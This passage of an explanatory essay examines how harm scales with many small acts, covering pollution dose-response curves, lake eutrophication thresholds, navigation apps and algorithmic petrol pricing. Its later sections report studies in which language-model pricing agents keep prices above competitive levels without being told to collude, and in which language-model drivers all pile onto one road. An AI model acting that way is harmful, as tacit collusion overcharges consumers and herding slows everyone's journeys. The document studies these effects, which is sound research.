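The flattening curve can't be right down to zero concentration. It makes the death rate proportional to the concentration raised to the power 0.083, which would mean that nobody dies in perfectly clean air. Goodkind and colleagues note that data are sparse at the lowest concentrations and that the curve may become convex there, making it S-shaped overall. They see little doubt that it flattens at very high concentrations. A regulator can therefore be more confident that a small cut in pollution has little effect in a very polluted city than that it has a large effect in a very clean one.

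The reason the curve flattens is also uncertain. One suggestion is that small doses already saturate the processes in cells and blood through which smoke harms the heart, so further doses add less harm.

### Small cuts and large cuts

On the flattening curve, cutting pollution in the invented city from 100 to 99 µg/m³ saves 8 lives a year. Multiplying by 90 gives an estimate of about 720 for a cut to 10 µg/m³. The curve gives 1,678, because each microgram removed saves more lives than the one before.

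Suppose that each microgram costs $150 million a year to remove and that the city values each life saved at $10 million. Removing the first microgram brings benefits of only $80 million, so an official who weighs one step at a time removes none. Going halfway, to 50 µg/m³, brings a net loss of $2.1 billion a year. The project breaks even only at about 20 µg/m³, and at 10 µg/m³ it brings a net gain of $3.3 billion a year.

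William Baumol and David Bradford showed in 1972 that marginal tests can fail in this way whenever an activity harms others severely enough to break the convexity conditions that normally guarantee a single best outcome. For example, smoke from a factory raises a neighboring laundry's costs until the laundry closes or moves away, and after that more smoke costs it nothing. The town may do well with clean air and a laundry or with a busy factory and no laundry. A tax set at marginal harm can support either arrangement, so officials have to compare the total benefits and costs of each.

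Whether real clean-air policy falls into this trap depends on how quickly the cost of cutting pollution rises with each further cut. The example above keeps that cost constant. Goodkind and colleagues consider a trap very unlikely in their 2014 model, because the cost of each factory's next cut rises quickly. They ran the model 1,000 times with different costs and emissions, for an imaginary region the size of several American states, divided into 600 squares.

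The best policy still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. It typically cut emissions by 22 per cent and prevented about 4,000 deaths a year with the nearly straight curve, compared with 38 per cent and 8,950 deaths with the flattening curve. When one factory cuts its emissions, the cleaner air also changes the value of further cuts, including its neighbours'. Those cuts become more valuable on the flattening curve and slightly less valuable on the nearly straight one.

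With the flattening curve, a cut in pollution helps each person more where the air is already clean, but those places usually have few people. So the best policy cut emissions by 51 per cent in the most populated tenth of squares and by 22 per cent in the least populated tenth. It also left slightly less inequality in air quality than a single legal limit for the whole region, because particles drift and a cut in one place cleans the air in many others.

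Goodkind, Coggins and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Point Source Abatement Technology Adoption*, repeated the exercise with the actual costs of controls at 36,397 American power plants, factories and other sources. The shape of the curve mattered less here. After allowing for uncertainty about the death rate and the value of a life, the optimal cut in damage in the middle half of their results was 32 to 46 per cent with the nearly straight curve and 44 to 53 per cent with the flattening one. Most cheap controls were worth installing on either curve, and costs rose steeply beyond those. The gap between the curves grew substantially when they assumed that particle concentrations everywhere had already halved.

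Because one plant barely changes the air people breathe, Goodkind and colleagues could treat the benefit per ton as constant for any single source, but not when all sources changed together. This is the distinction made earlier between one act and a large block of acts.

### How a lake turns turbid

Sewage and runoff from fertilised fields carry phosphorus into lakes, where it feeds algae. In a clear shallow lake, rooted plants hold the mud in place and compete with the algae for nutrients. They also shelter tiny animals that graze on algae. When algae multiply, they shade the plants, which die back. Waves then stir up the bare mud and release more phosphorus.

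Deep lakes have another internal source of nutrients, which Stephen Carpenter describes in *Regime Shifts in Lakes*. In summer the cold bottom water can't take up oxygen from the air, and dead algae that sink into it use up oxygen as they rot. While oxygen remains, iron in the mud binds phosphorus. When the oxygen runs out, the iron dissolves and releases the phosphorus, which feeds more algae.

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, put both kinds of feedback into a model with a single equation. (Eutrophication is the over-enrichment of a lake with nutrients.) *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* gives a simplified version:

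$$X_{t+1}=X_t-bX_t+\frac{X_t^q}{1+X_t^q}+a_t$$

$X_t$ is the phosphorus in the lake in year $t$. People add $a_t$ during the year, and a fraction $b$ leaves the water by flowing out or settling to the bottom. The third term, phosphorus returning from the mud, is small when $X$ is low, rises quickly as $X$ approaches 1 and then levels off. A larger exponent $q$ makes the rise more sudden, and $q$ ranges from about 2 in a cold, deep lake to about 20 in a warm, shallow one.

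The lake is in balance when the phosphorus coming in each year equals the phosphorus going out. With $q=2$, this means that

$$a=bX-\frac{X^2}{1+X^2}$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.52. As $X$ rises from zero, the right-hand side climbs to 0.0735 at $X=0.31$, falls to 0.0196 at $X=0.96$ and then climbs again. If the yearly input is between 0.0196 and 0.0735, the lake can therefore settle at either of two levels, depending on its history.

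| Yearly phosphorus input | Phosphorus in a lake that has stayed clear | Phosphorus in a lake already turbid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | cannot stay turbid |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.25 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| 0.08 | cannot stay clear | 1.47 |

Raising the input from 0.01 to 0.07 adds only 0.22 to the phosphorus in a clear lake. The next 0.01 eventually adds 1.23, and a further 0.01 adds about 0.04. A farmer who spreads slightly more fertiliser therefore does little further harm to a lake that is already turbid, just as an extra microgram of air pollution does little further harm in a very dirty city.

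The lake shows hysteresis. Once it is turbid, cutting the input by three quarters, from 0.08 to 0.02, removes only a third of the phosphorus in the water, so someone who judged the effort by the first few cuts would probably give up. The turbid state disappears and the lake clears only when the input falls just below 0.0196, about 27 per cent of the level that tipped the lake.

The model also shows why a lake can seem to change suddenly after years without warning. If the input rises from 0.07 to 0.08 and stays there, phosphorus takes 20 years to climb from 0.24 to 0.38, then rises faster and passes 1 in about year 42. If the input returned to 0.07 in year 20, the lake would still recover. By year 25 it would be too late, because phosphorus would have passed 0.40, the level above which mud and runoff together add it faster than the lake loses it, even at the lower input.

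Carpenter and colleagues sorted lakes into three types by how they respond to cuts in phosphorus inputs. Reversible lakes recover at once, in proportion to the cut. Hysteretic lakes recover only after extreme, sustained cuts, and irreversible lakes need some other treatment, such as dredging. With $q=2$, a lake is irreversible when $b$ is below 0.5, as the University of Basel's *The Economics of Shallow Lakes* notes. At $X=1$ the mud returns 0.5 a year, more than the lake loses, so the lake stays turbid even with no input.

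### What real lakes have done

Lake Washington, beside Seattle, recovered quickly. Between 1963 and 1967, engineers diverted nearly all the sewage away from the lake. By 1975 phosphorus had fallen from 70 to 16 milligrams per cubic metre, and people could see four metres down instead of one.

Shagawa Lake in Minnesota did not recover in the same way. A new treatment plant cut the lake's phosphorus inputs by more than 80 per cent in 1973. Standard models predicted that the average phosphorus concentration would fall from 51 to 12 milligrams per cubic metre, but it fell only to 29. Summer concentrations did not change, and severe algal blooms continued because the mud kept releasing phosphorus. The lake had still not recovered in 1991.

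Eighteen years without recovery doesn't prove that Shagawa had a second stable state. *Regime Shifts in Lakes* says the mud may eventually run out of phosphorus, as it has in other lakes that recovered late. Slow recovery and hysteresis can look the same for decades, so the difference may hardly matter to anyone deciding what to pour into a lake today.

A more detailed simulation in *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* also produces hysteresis. The simulated lake can be either clear or turbid at any input between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day. Once it turns turbid at the upper limit, it clears only after the input falls by about 65 per cent. But a 2026 review, *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, still describes shallow lakes only as "posited" to have two stable states. Whether a given lake has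 them depends on its depth profile, how its water circulates and how much conditions fluctuate.

The lake model is therefore best read as a description of how lakes can behave. Some lakes behave much like it, but others, such as Lake Washington, don't.

### A threshold at an unknown point

Lake managers rarely know exactly where the tipping point is, and the weather can push a lake past it. In the example with $b=0.52$, a single storm would have to add 0.56 of phosphorus to tip a clear lake with a yearly input of 0.04. With a yearly input of 0.07, the lake is still clear, but a storm adding 0.16 would be enough to tip it.

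Carpenter and colleagues calculated the level of pollutant input that would bring the greatest combined benefit from a healthy lake and from farming and other polluting activities. Random weather, policy delays and uncertainty about the lake usually lowered that level, probably because setting the limit slightly too low costs a little farm income, while setting it slightly too high can mean losing the healthy lake.

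Suppose that exactly one of 100 possible acts will cross a threshold whose position is unknown, and that each act has a 1% chance of being the one. The marginal harm of an act then depends on whether people would notice the crossing.

| Acts already done | Chance that the next act crosses, if people would have noticed a crossing and none has occurred | Chance that the next act crosses, if a crossing would go unnoticed | Chance of having crossed already, if unnoticed |
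|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 50 per cent |
| 90 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 90 per cent |

Suppose a person opens 100 drawers in order, one of which triggers an alarm. If the alarm rings in the room, silence after 50 drawers means that the trigger is in one of the other 50. If it rings in a distant building, the person wouldn't hear it, so after 50 drawers, drawer 51 is no more likely to have the trigger than it was at the start.

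The two columns of chances are consistent. After 50 acts, there is an even chance that the crossing has already happened, in which case the next act can't cause it. If it hasn't happened, the next act has a 1 in 50 chance of causing it. Someone who would have noticed a crossing knows which case applies, but someone who wouldn't has to average over both, which gives half of 1 in 50, or 1 in 100.

If crossing does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm of the next act starts at 10 units. If people would notice a crossing, that figure rises to 20 after 50 acts without one and to 100 after 90. If they wouldn't notice, it stays at 10, so expected total harm rises in a straight line even though the actual harm comes all at once. The low figure isn't reassuring by the ninetieth act, because the damage has probably already happened. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations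 climate panel, cites a related result that accepting the collapse of a major ocean circulation may be cheaper than drastic emissions cuts if the collapse seems very likely to come soon anyway.

Most real crossings fall between these two extremes. If a past crossing would have become visible by now with probability $s$, and nothing has shown after $k$ acts, the chance that the next act crosses is

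$$\frac{1}{100-sk}$$

The noticed case is $s = 1$, and the unnoticed case is $s = 0$. With $s$ at one half, the chance after 90 quiet acts is 1 in 55. The lake in the example takes 20 years to change much, so $s$ would be low for recent additions of phosphorus, and clear water would be weak evidence that the lake had not passed its tipping point. The same applies to any threshold in how much people can delegate to AI and still keep control, if losing control would take years to show.

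Monitoring can raise $s$. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* describes a whole-lake experiment in which researchers altered the food web and watched for warning signs. The lake's measurements began to vary more, and the lake took longer to settle after disturbances, more than a year before the shift was complete.

After 90 safe acts, the next one looks more dangerous because a threshold is certain to lie somewhere among the 100 acts. If there is instead an even chance of no threshold, the next act's chance of crossing one is 1 in 200 at the start, 1 in 150 after 50 safe acts and 1 in 110 after 90, assuming that people would notice a crossing. Each safe act leaves fewer places for a threshold to be, but it also makes it more likely that there is none. If every act carries the same independent risk of unknown size, a clean record lowers the estimated danger.

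Noticing that a threshold has been crossed helps only people who act in steps and can still stop. Someone who commits to 50 of the 100 acts at once has an even chance of crossing it, and monitoring doesn't change that chance. Stopping may also come too late. If the lake's $b$ were 0.4, the water would stay turbid even if a manager ended all phosphorus inputs the day they noticed the change.

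## Road traffic and route choices left to apps

Drivers both cause congestion and suffer from it. Each driver bears her own lost time but not the delay she causes everyone else, which is several times as large. Many drivers now let a navigation app choose their route. When one more driver starts using an app, the number of cars can stay the same while their routes change, which may shorten or lengthen other people's journeys.

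### One more car

Traffic engineers in the United States commonly estimate driving time with a formula named after the Bureau of Public Roads, a former federal agency:

$$t=t_0\left(1+0.15\left(\frac{v}{c}\right)^4\right)$$

Here $t_0$ is the travel time on an empty road, $v$ is the traffic in cars per hour, and $c$ is the road's rated capacity, which traffic can exceed. *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (Storch, Schröder and Timme, 2021) gives a general version in which the 0.15 can differ from road to road.

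The average delay per car is $0.15\,t_0(v/c)^4$. Total delay is the average delay times the number of cars, so it grows with the fifth power of traffic. The elasticity of harm is 5, so one more car adds five times the average delay, however busy the road is. The table shows delays in minutes on a road that takes ten minutes when empty.

| Traffic | Average delay | Delay added by one more car | Part that falls on others |
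|---|---|---|---|
| Half of capacity | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| At capacity | 1.5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 1.2 times capacity | 3.1 | 15.6 | 12.4 |

At capacity, the extra driver loses 1.5 minutes and delays the others by a total of 6 minutes. If the road carries 1,800 cars an hour, that is a fifth of a second each, which nobody notices.

### Charging for congestion

A congestion charge makes drivers pay for the delay they cause others. On the ten-minute road at capacity, it should cover 6 minutes rather than 7.5, because the driver already experiences her own delay. If an hour of people's time is worth $20, the charge is $2 at capacity and about 12 cents at half capacity. But a charge would lead some drivers to travel at other times or not at all, so the best charge for a road now at capacity is below $2, just as the best smoke tax in Baumol and Oates's example was below the damage from today's output.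 Real charges are cruder. Stockholm, which Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017) discuss in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, charges drivers at a cordon rather than road by road.

A charge can also move drivers from one road to another. Storch and colleagues use an example that goes back to Pigou, in which 1,000 commuters choose between two roads. Suppose the long road always takes 60 minutes and the short one takes $60(n/700)^4$ minutes when $n$ people use it. People switch to the short road while it is faster, until 700 use it and it also takes 60 minutes. Everyone then travels for an hour, just as they would without the short road.

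The average time is lowest, at 37.5 minutes, when only 468 people use the short road, which then takes 12 minutes. Another driver on the short road would spend 12 minutes and add a total of 48 minutes to the others' trips. Together these equal the hour she would spend on the long road, so the group would gain nothing if she switched. Charging drivers on the short road the equivalent of 48 minutes produces this split. Each driver still gives up the equivalent of an hour, in time or money, so society's entire gain is the revenue from the charge.

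In what traffic researchers call a user equilibrium, no driver can save time by switching roads. Travel times are then equal on all the roads in use, but drivers' total travel time is lowest when marginal times are equal, meaning that one more driver would add the same amount to the total on any of those roads. An app that finds each driver the fastest route pushes traffic towards the user equilibrium.

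### The first users of an app

Most of the early research on traffic information, from around 1991, found that informed drivers benefited greatly when there were few of them, according to Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018). Those drivers could use empty side roads that others didn't know about.

Keimer and colleagues simulated this on the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles and two parallel city streets, with 27,500 vehicles an hour. When nobody used an app, most traffic stayed on the freeway, which was slow, while the streets were fast. As app use grew, drivers moved to the streets, and travel times on the three routes became equal when about 17 per cent used an app.

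In a model of this kind, further users don't change the number of cars on each route, because the app has no faster route to offer them. The marginal effect is zero from then on, even though the average effect per app user is not zero.

*Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) describes a similar plateau in a simulation of Schattdorf, a Swiss village. Rerouting 5 per cent of vehicles in each six-minute interval reduced residents' exposure to nitrogen dioxide, but rerouting 10 or 15 per cent reduced it no further because the vehicles with a faster alternative had already switched. This was a single run in a village with several parallel streets, and a village with one main road would offer little scope for rerouting.

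The plateau can also come at a much higher level of app use. *Personalized Pareto-Improving Pricing-and-Routing Schemes for Near-Optimum Freight Routing* (2019) cites a simulation of the whole Los Angeles network by Cabannes and colleagues, in which traffic reached the user equilibrium only when every driver used an app. A city has many pairs of starting points and destinations, and a few app users can't equalize travel times for all of them.

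Traffic on the I-210 corridor can be poorly distributed even when travel times are equal. Keimer and colleagues note that city streets handle through traffic less efficiently than freeways because of lights and stop signs. Travel time also leaves out other harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets* describes detours that wore out small roads and put pedestrians in danger. Those harms may continue for as long as the detours do, even when one more app user adds nothing to them.

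### When the short road fills up

Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, modelled two roads between the same two places. The short road is 0.875 km long and carries up to 900 cars an hour, and the long one is 1.35 km long and carries up to 1,800. A third of the drivers without an app take the short road, regardless of traffic. App users take whichever road is faster at the time.

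With 1,500 cars an hour, the model's formulas give an average journey of 7.0 minutes without the app. The average is shortest, at 6.3 minutes, when 27.5 per cent of drivers use the app. It then rises by only a quarter of a second until the share reaches 29.6 per cent, where travel times are equal, and stays constant after that.

The marginal effects are larger than that quarter of a second. The first driver whom the app moves to the short road saves 4 minutes herself and saves the others 3.4 minutes in total. The last one to move before travel times become equal saves herself almost nothing and adds about 34 seconds to the others' total travel time. Very few drivers make these harmful moves, so the moves hardly affect the average.

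With 2,100 cars an hour and an app share above about 15 per cent, more drivers head for the short road than it can carry, and a queue builds up at its entrance. The app keeps sending people there because the model's travel times don't include the queue. By the same formulas, once the share passes about 42 per cent, some 385 cars an hour can't get onto the short road, even though the long road has room for almost 1,000 more.

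A real app would probably count the queue, so this result may exaggerate the danger. The result also assumes that drivers almost always follow the app. When Toso and colleagues made drivers respond only weakly to differences in travel time, the same failure appeared only when nearly everyone used the app.

They also tested the busier case in a simulator that tracks individual vehicles. Traffic again backed up on the access road as app use grew, but the congestion levelled off instead of growing without limit as it does in the model. When a large share of drivers used apps, total travel time on the two roads fell because fewer cars were reaching them. An official who measured only those two roads would have thought traffic was improving.

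### What drivers would do without the app

Storch and colleagues found a less favourable result for early users. In their simulation of Pigou's two roads, drivers without an app learn from their own journeys, and app users also receive information pooled from other users. If drivers strongly prefer whichever road seems faster, average travel time rises steadily with the app share and is never lower than without the app. If their preference is weaker, the app share does not affect average travel time.

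In Toso and colleagues' model, drivers without an app never adjust to traffic, so the first app users correct an obvious mistake. In Storch and colleagues' model, drivers have already learned to divide themselves between the roads fairly well, so the app has little to correct. The benefit from the first drivers who delegate to an app therefore depends on how well people were choosing routes before.

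In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from real navigation services. They raised the share of drivers following a service from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, while the other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions usually fell at first as the share grew, but in some cases they later rose again, most clearly in Rome.

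| Service, in Rome | Share of drivers with the lowest emissions | Emissions at high use, compared with no use |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Maps | 20 per cent | 9.1 per cent higher |
| Mapbox | 40 per cent | 4.6 per cent higher |
| Google Maps | 40 per cent | 2.2 per cent higher |
| TomTom's fastest route | 40 per cent | 0.5 per cent higher |

In Milan, by contrast, emissions were 19 to 22 per cent lower when everyone followed Google Maps or one of TomTom's services. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that this is because the services moved Milan's traffic onto lightly used main roads, but Rome's onto roads that were already busy. The convexity of delay on each road would explain why the choice of roads matters so much. TomTom's eco-routing, which also takes fuel use into account, showed much the same pattern.

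The simulated services based their routes on typical traffic, so they couldn't steer drivers away from jams their own advice was creating. Live apps might do better, although Cornacchia and colleagues expect the feedback between apps and traffic to make the concentration worse.

Live information can also make traffic swing back and forth. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, modelled drivers who can change route at every junction as soon as congestion changes. On two parallel highways, the traffic can keep shifting between them without settling. The paper does not give the share of drivers using apps at which this begins. In the model, making drivers react more slowly stops the swings, and an app could do this by updating its advice less often.

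### People and AI agents on the same roads

The experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) comes closest to directly measuring how harm changes with the AI share. Groups of 20 played a traffic game for 40 rounds. Each player chose one of two identical roads, and a road's travel time rose from 20 minutes when nearly empty to 100 minutes when everyone used it. An even split gave an average travel time of 60 minutes.

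Some players were people and others were AI agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI language model. Before each round, all players received a message that named the road that had been less crowded the day before and warned that many drivers would see the same information and switch to it. The agents took the warning as a reason to avoid that road, so nearly all of them chose the other one, which therefore stayed crowded. The last column of the table is calculated from the group averages.

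| AI agents among the 20 players | Average time, whole group | Average time, people | Average time, AI agents | Change in the group's total time per added agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 min | 61.8 min | – | – |
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | −2 min |
| 10 | 61.9 min | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | +2 min |
| 15 | 71.0 min | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | +36 min |
| 20 | about 96 min | – | about 96 min | about +100 min |

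The first ten agents did almost no harm, because people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. Ten people can still balance ten agents on one road. With fifteen agents on one road, the average travel time can't fall below 70 minutes even if all five people take the other road, and these groups came within a minute of that limit. Harm rose steeply once people could no longer fully compensate for the agents. People compensated without knowing how many agents there were. Their average guess of the agents' share was between 63 and 69 per cent, whether the true share was 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

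The top and bottom rows come from separate sessions with different incentives, so the changes next to them are less certain. The curve also depends heavily on the message and the model. In groups of 50 agents, the warning raised the average from 64 to 95 minutes. It added only about 3 minutes for agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for those on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering cut the average to between 70 and 75 minutes. But agents running on GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning.

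Much of the harm came from agents choosing the same road. In groups of 20 made up entirely of agents, the average travel time was 95 minutes when every agent received the warning and 71 minutes when every agent received only the previous day's travel times. The average fell to 65 minutes when five agents received the warning and fifteen received the travel times. All the agents used the same model, but they chose different roads more often when they had different information.

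### Routing for the network

A navigation service could instead choose routes that reduce total travel time. Google Research tested a modest version of this in ten large American cities, in what it calls the first large-scale, real-world study of using navigation platforms to improve traffic. For six months, Google Maps alternated from day to day between its usual routes and ones that steered some trips away from chosen congested stretches of road. Speeds on those stretches rose by a median of about 2 per cent.

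This evidence comes from real roads, but the company was testing its own product. The experiment changed the app's objective, not the number of people using it, so it can't show where these cities are on the curve of app use. Cornacchia and colleagues explain that a field test of the share of drivers using apps would be difficult, because a provider sees only its own users and nobody can repeat a morning's traffic under the same conditions with a different share.

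Google's detours took about as long as the usual routes, so the drivers it diverted gave up little. Larger cuts in average travel time can require some drivers to accept much longer trips. In Pigou's example, average time is lowest when 532 people drive for an hour and 468 drive for 12 minutes. An app that produced this split would have to send some users the slow way every day, and they could leave for a rival app that didn't. A congestion charge avoids this problem because drivers on the fast road pay for the time they save, so nobody gains by switching roads.

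## Petrol stations that let software set prices

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that German petrol stations' margins (the retail price minus the wholesale cost) rose sharply when two neighbouring stations both let software set their prices. When only one did, drivers seemed to pay about the same as before. This is rare evidence from a real market that the harm from delegating a decision can depend on whether someone else has delegated too.

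### Working out which stations had adopted

Trade publications reported that pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017, but there was no public record of who bought it. The researchers instead looked for stations whose pricing behaviour had changed abruptly, using the record of every price change that German stations have had to report to a government unit in real time since 2013.

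Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise the method used in the version the journal accepted. It relies on four markers: how often a station changes its price each day, how fast it responds to competitors, how strongly it reacts to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacts to local weather. For each marker, the researchers found the week in which a break in the station's behaviour best fitted its data. They counted a station as having adopted the software if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified. Breaks can coincide by chance, but most of these coinciding breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when the software was arriving.

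Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station that buys software may also have a new manager or a changing local market. The researchers therefore used an instrument, something that affects margins only by making adoption more likely. They chose adoption by the brand's headquarters. A headquarters can subsidise the software or train staff to use it, and its decision shouldn't depend on conditions at any single station. They couldn't observe headquarters' decisions either, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy.

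This instrument fails if the adopting brands also made another margin-raising change at the same time. In a January 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues also used the quality of local broadband as an instrument, since the software needs broadband and brands don't control its quality. The estimated effects were similar, though somewhat larger.

### What happened to margins

According to Clark and Ershov, adopting the software raised a station's margin by about 15 per cent on average. The published paper finds an increase only at stations with local competitors. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

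The estimates changed as the researchers revised the paper:

| Version | Stations counted as adopters | Margins when some stations adopt | Margins when all adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper, two-station markets | – | No change | 28 per cent higher |
| 2021 draft, two-station markets | About 30 per cent | No change | 38 per cent higher (3.2 cents a litre) |
| Accepted version, two- and three-station markets | About 20 per cent | No increase | Almost 40 per cent higher |

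The pattern is therefore more reliable than any one number. But all the versions infer adoption from pricing behaviour, which can change for other reasons. If a rival starts changing prices ten times a day, a manager without software may also start changing prices more often and responding faster. Those are two of the four markers, so the method could count both stations as adopters when only one had bought software. Some of the harm that the study attributes to joint adoption might then come from a single adopter.

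*Algorithmic collusion*, a critical review from 2021, classed the 2020 result as "weak positive". Clark and Ershov themselves call for a census of pricing software, partly because nobody outside the industry can see whether rival stations use the same program. If they do, its supplier could be coordinating their prices.

### The first adopter and the last

In the 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, margins did not change when only one station adopted pricing software, but adoption by two stations raised them by 28 per cent. The average effect was therefore 14 percentage points per adoption, although the first added nothing and the second added all 28.

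Once both stations use software, removing it from either one would remove the whole 28 points, so either can count as the last to adopt it. A regulator who charged each station as if it were the last would collect 56 in total for a harm of 28, twice the harm, as on a quadratic curve.

A flat charge also leads to the wrong decisions here. Suppose software saves each station staff time worth 20, in the same units as the harm. The best outcome is for one station to adopt it, which saves 20 and harms nobody.

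| Charge | Stations that adopt | Savings minus harm |
|---|---|---|
| 14 each (the average) | Both | 12 |
| 28 each (as if last) | Neither | 0 |
| 0 for the first, 28 for the second | One | 20 |

The last row works like Collinge and Oates's numbered permits. Spulber's defence of a flat rate doesn't apply, because one station's adoption raises marginal harm from 0 to 28.

A station often has to decide whether to adopt the software before it knows what its rival will do. If the rival has a one in four chance of adopting it regardless, the expected harm of the station's own adoption is 7 points. Adopting first is therefore harmless only if no other station is likely to follow.

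### Why it might take two

Suppose two stations each sell 500 litres an hour at a margin of 9 cents, earning €45 an hour. If one cuts its price by a cent, it sells 700 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents and earns €56. Once the other matches the cut, each sells 500 litres again and earns €40. Over an 18-hour day, if the rival takes six hours to respond, the station that cut first gains €66 and then loses €60, leaving it €6 better off than if it had kept its price. If the rival responds within a minute, the cut costs the station about €90.

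When only one station has fast software, the slow station has no reason to undercut it, but the fast one can still profit by undercutting the slow one. High prices are safe from undercutting by either station only when both respond quickly. Software that adjusts its prices according to past profits could learn to keep them high without anyone instructing it to collude.

The German data fit this account. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would have given the programs time to learn. Stations in these markets became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

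Experiments can vary the number of algorithms directly. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, had people and pricing algorithms sell the same product in markets of two or three firms. The algorithms used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions and gradually estimates the long-run profit of each. They trained against each other beforehand and no longer learned when they faced people. The competitive price was 1 and the monopoly price was 4.

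| Algorithms in the market | Average price, two firms | Change from one more algorithm | Average price, three firms | Change from one more algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | – | 1.86 | – |
| 1 | 2.61 | +0.13 | 1.32 | −0.54 |
| 2 | 3.97 | +1.36 | 2.48 | +1.16 |
| 3 | – | – | 2.26 | −0.22 |

The two-firm results closely resemble the German ones. The first algorithm makes no statistically significant difference to the price, and the second raises it almost to the monopoly level. With three firms, the first algorithm seems to lower prices, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.07), and the second raises them. The third makes no significant difference, so the price increase comes before every firm has adopted an algorithm.

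The strategy of the algorithm that Werner chose to play against people helps explain this. It charges the monopoly price if every firm did so in the previous round, and drops to the competitive price if anyone undercut. It returns to the monopoly price only after a round in which every firm charged the competitive price. Two copies of it return to the monopoly price two rounds after a price cut. A person who doesn't know the rule may never charge the competitive price, which is needed to restore high prices.

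The harm from algorithms also depends on how people would have behaved without them, as it did with route apps. People in Werner's three-firm markets learned to keep prices high. Their average price rose from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the third, by which point they did as well as three algorithms. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Cooperation* (2026) that Q-learning programs tended to cooperate less than people in a related two-player game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, particularly when cooperation was risky. Replacing people with software therefore doesn't always make collusion easier.

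### When one algorithm is enough

The harm may not require joint adoption. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) study online retailers, some of which can change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. In their model, all firms can end up with higher prices when only one has the faster technology, even without collusion.

For example, suppose two sellers have no costs and each sells $12-2p+p'$ units, where $p$ is its own price and $p'$ is its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 4 and earn 32. Now suppose one uses software that always responds to the other's price with the most profitable price, $(12+p')/4$. The slower seller knows that if she raises her price, the software will raise its price too, so she charges 4.29 and the software charges 4.07. She earns 32.1, her rival earns 33.2, and customers pay more to both.

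In this example the first adoption does harm on its own. This happens only if the slower seller anticipates how the software will respond, and managers of German stations may not have done so when the software was new. The effect could also have been too small to detect. In either case, the finding that a single adopter has no effect may not hold in other markets.

The kind of algorithm also matters. Werner cites an earlier experiment in which one algorithm among three sellers raised prices, whereas his own seemed to lower them. The earlier algorithm used tit-for-tat, which copies what others did last time.

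### Language models as sellers

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested sellers running on DeepSeek-R1, an open language model, which they instructed to maximise long-run profit. Two of these sellers raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. When one faced a Q-learning program, prices were only 2 to 8 per cent above that level. Both markets consisted entirely of AI sellers, so the share of AI sellers alone wouldn't predict the harm. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning program couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to keep prices high, and that similar incompatibility might explain why margins in Germany rose only when all stations adopted pricing software.

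Adding more language-model sellers first increased the harm and then nearly removed it. Prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. These markets had no human sellers, so the figures measure the effect of market size rather than of replacing people with AI.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that the result also depends on how firms set up the model. Two agents that chose a price every round, with a full record of their rival's prices, could keep prices high, while two that updated their pricing less often, using summaries of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price. A single language model could also keep prices up when the other seller used a simple program that undercut its rival, by setting a high price for the program to follow.

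If high prices depend on several sellers, changing the behaviour of a few may be enough to bring prices down. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, simulated markets in which language models chose how much each firm produced. Prices returned to competitive levels when the few largest firms had to choose the most profitable output given the latest market results, even though the other firms could go on using language models.

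### From two stations to a whole society

In a market with two sellers, the AI share can only be none, half or all. Such a market can show that a second adoption does more harm than the first, but not how harm changes as the AI share of a whole society rises from 20 to 21 per cent.

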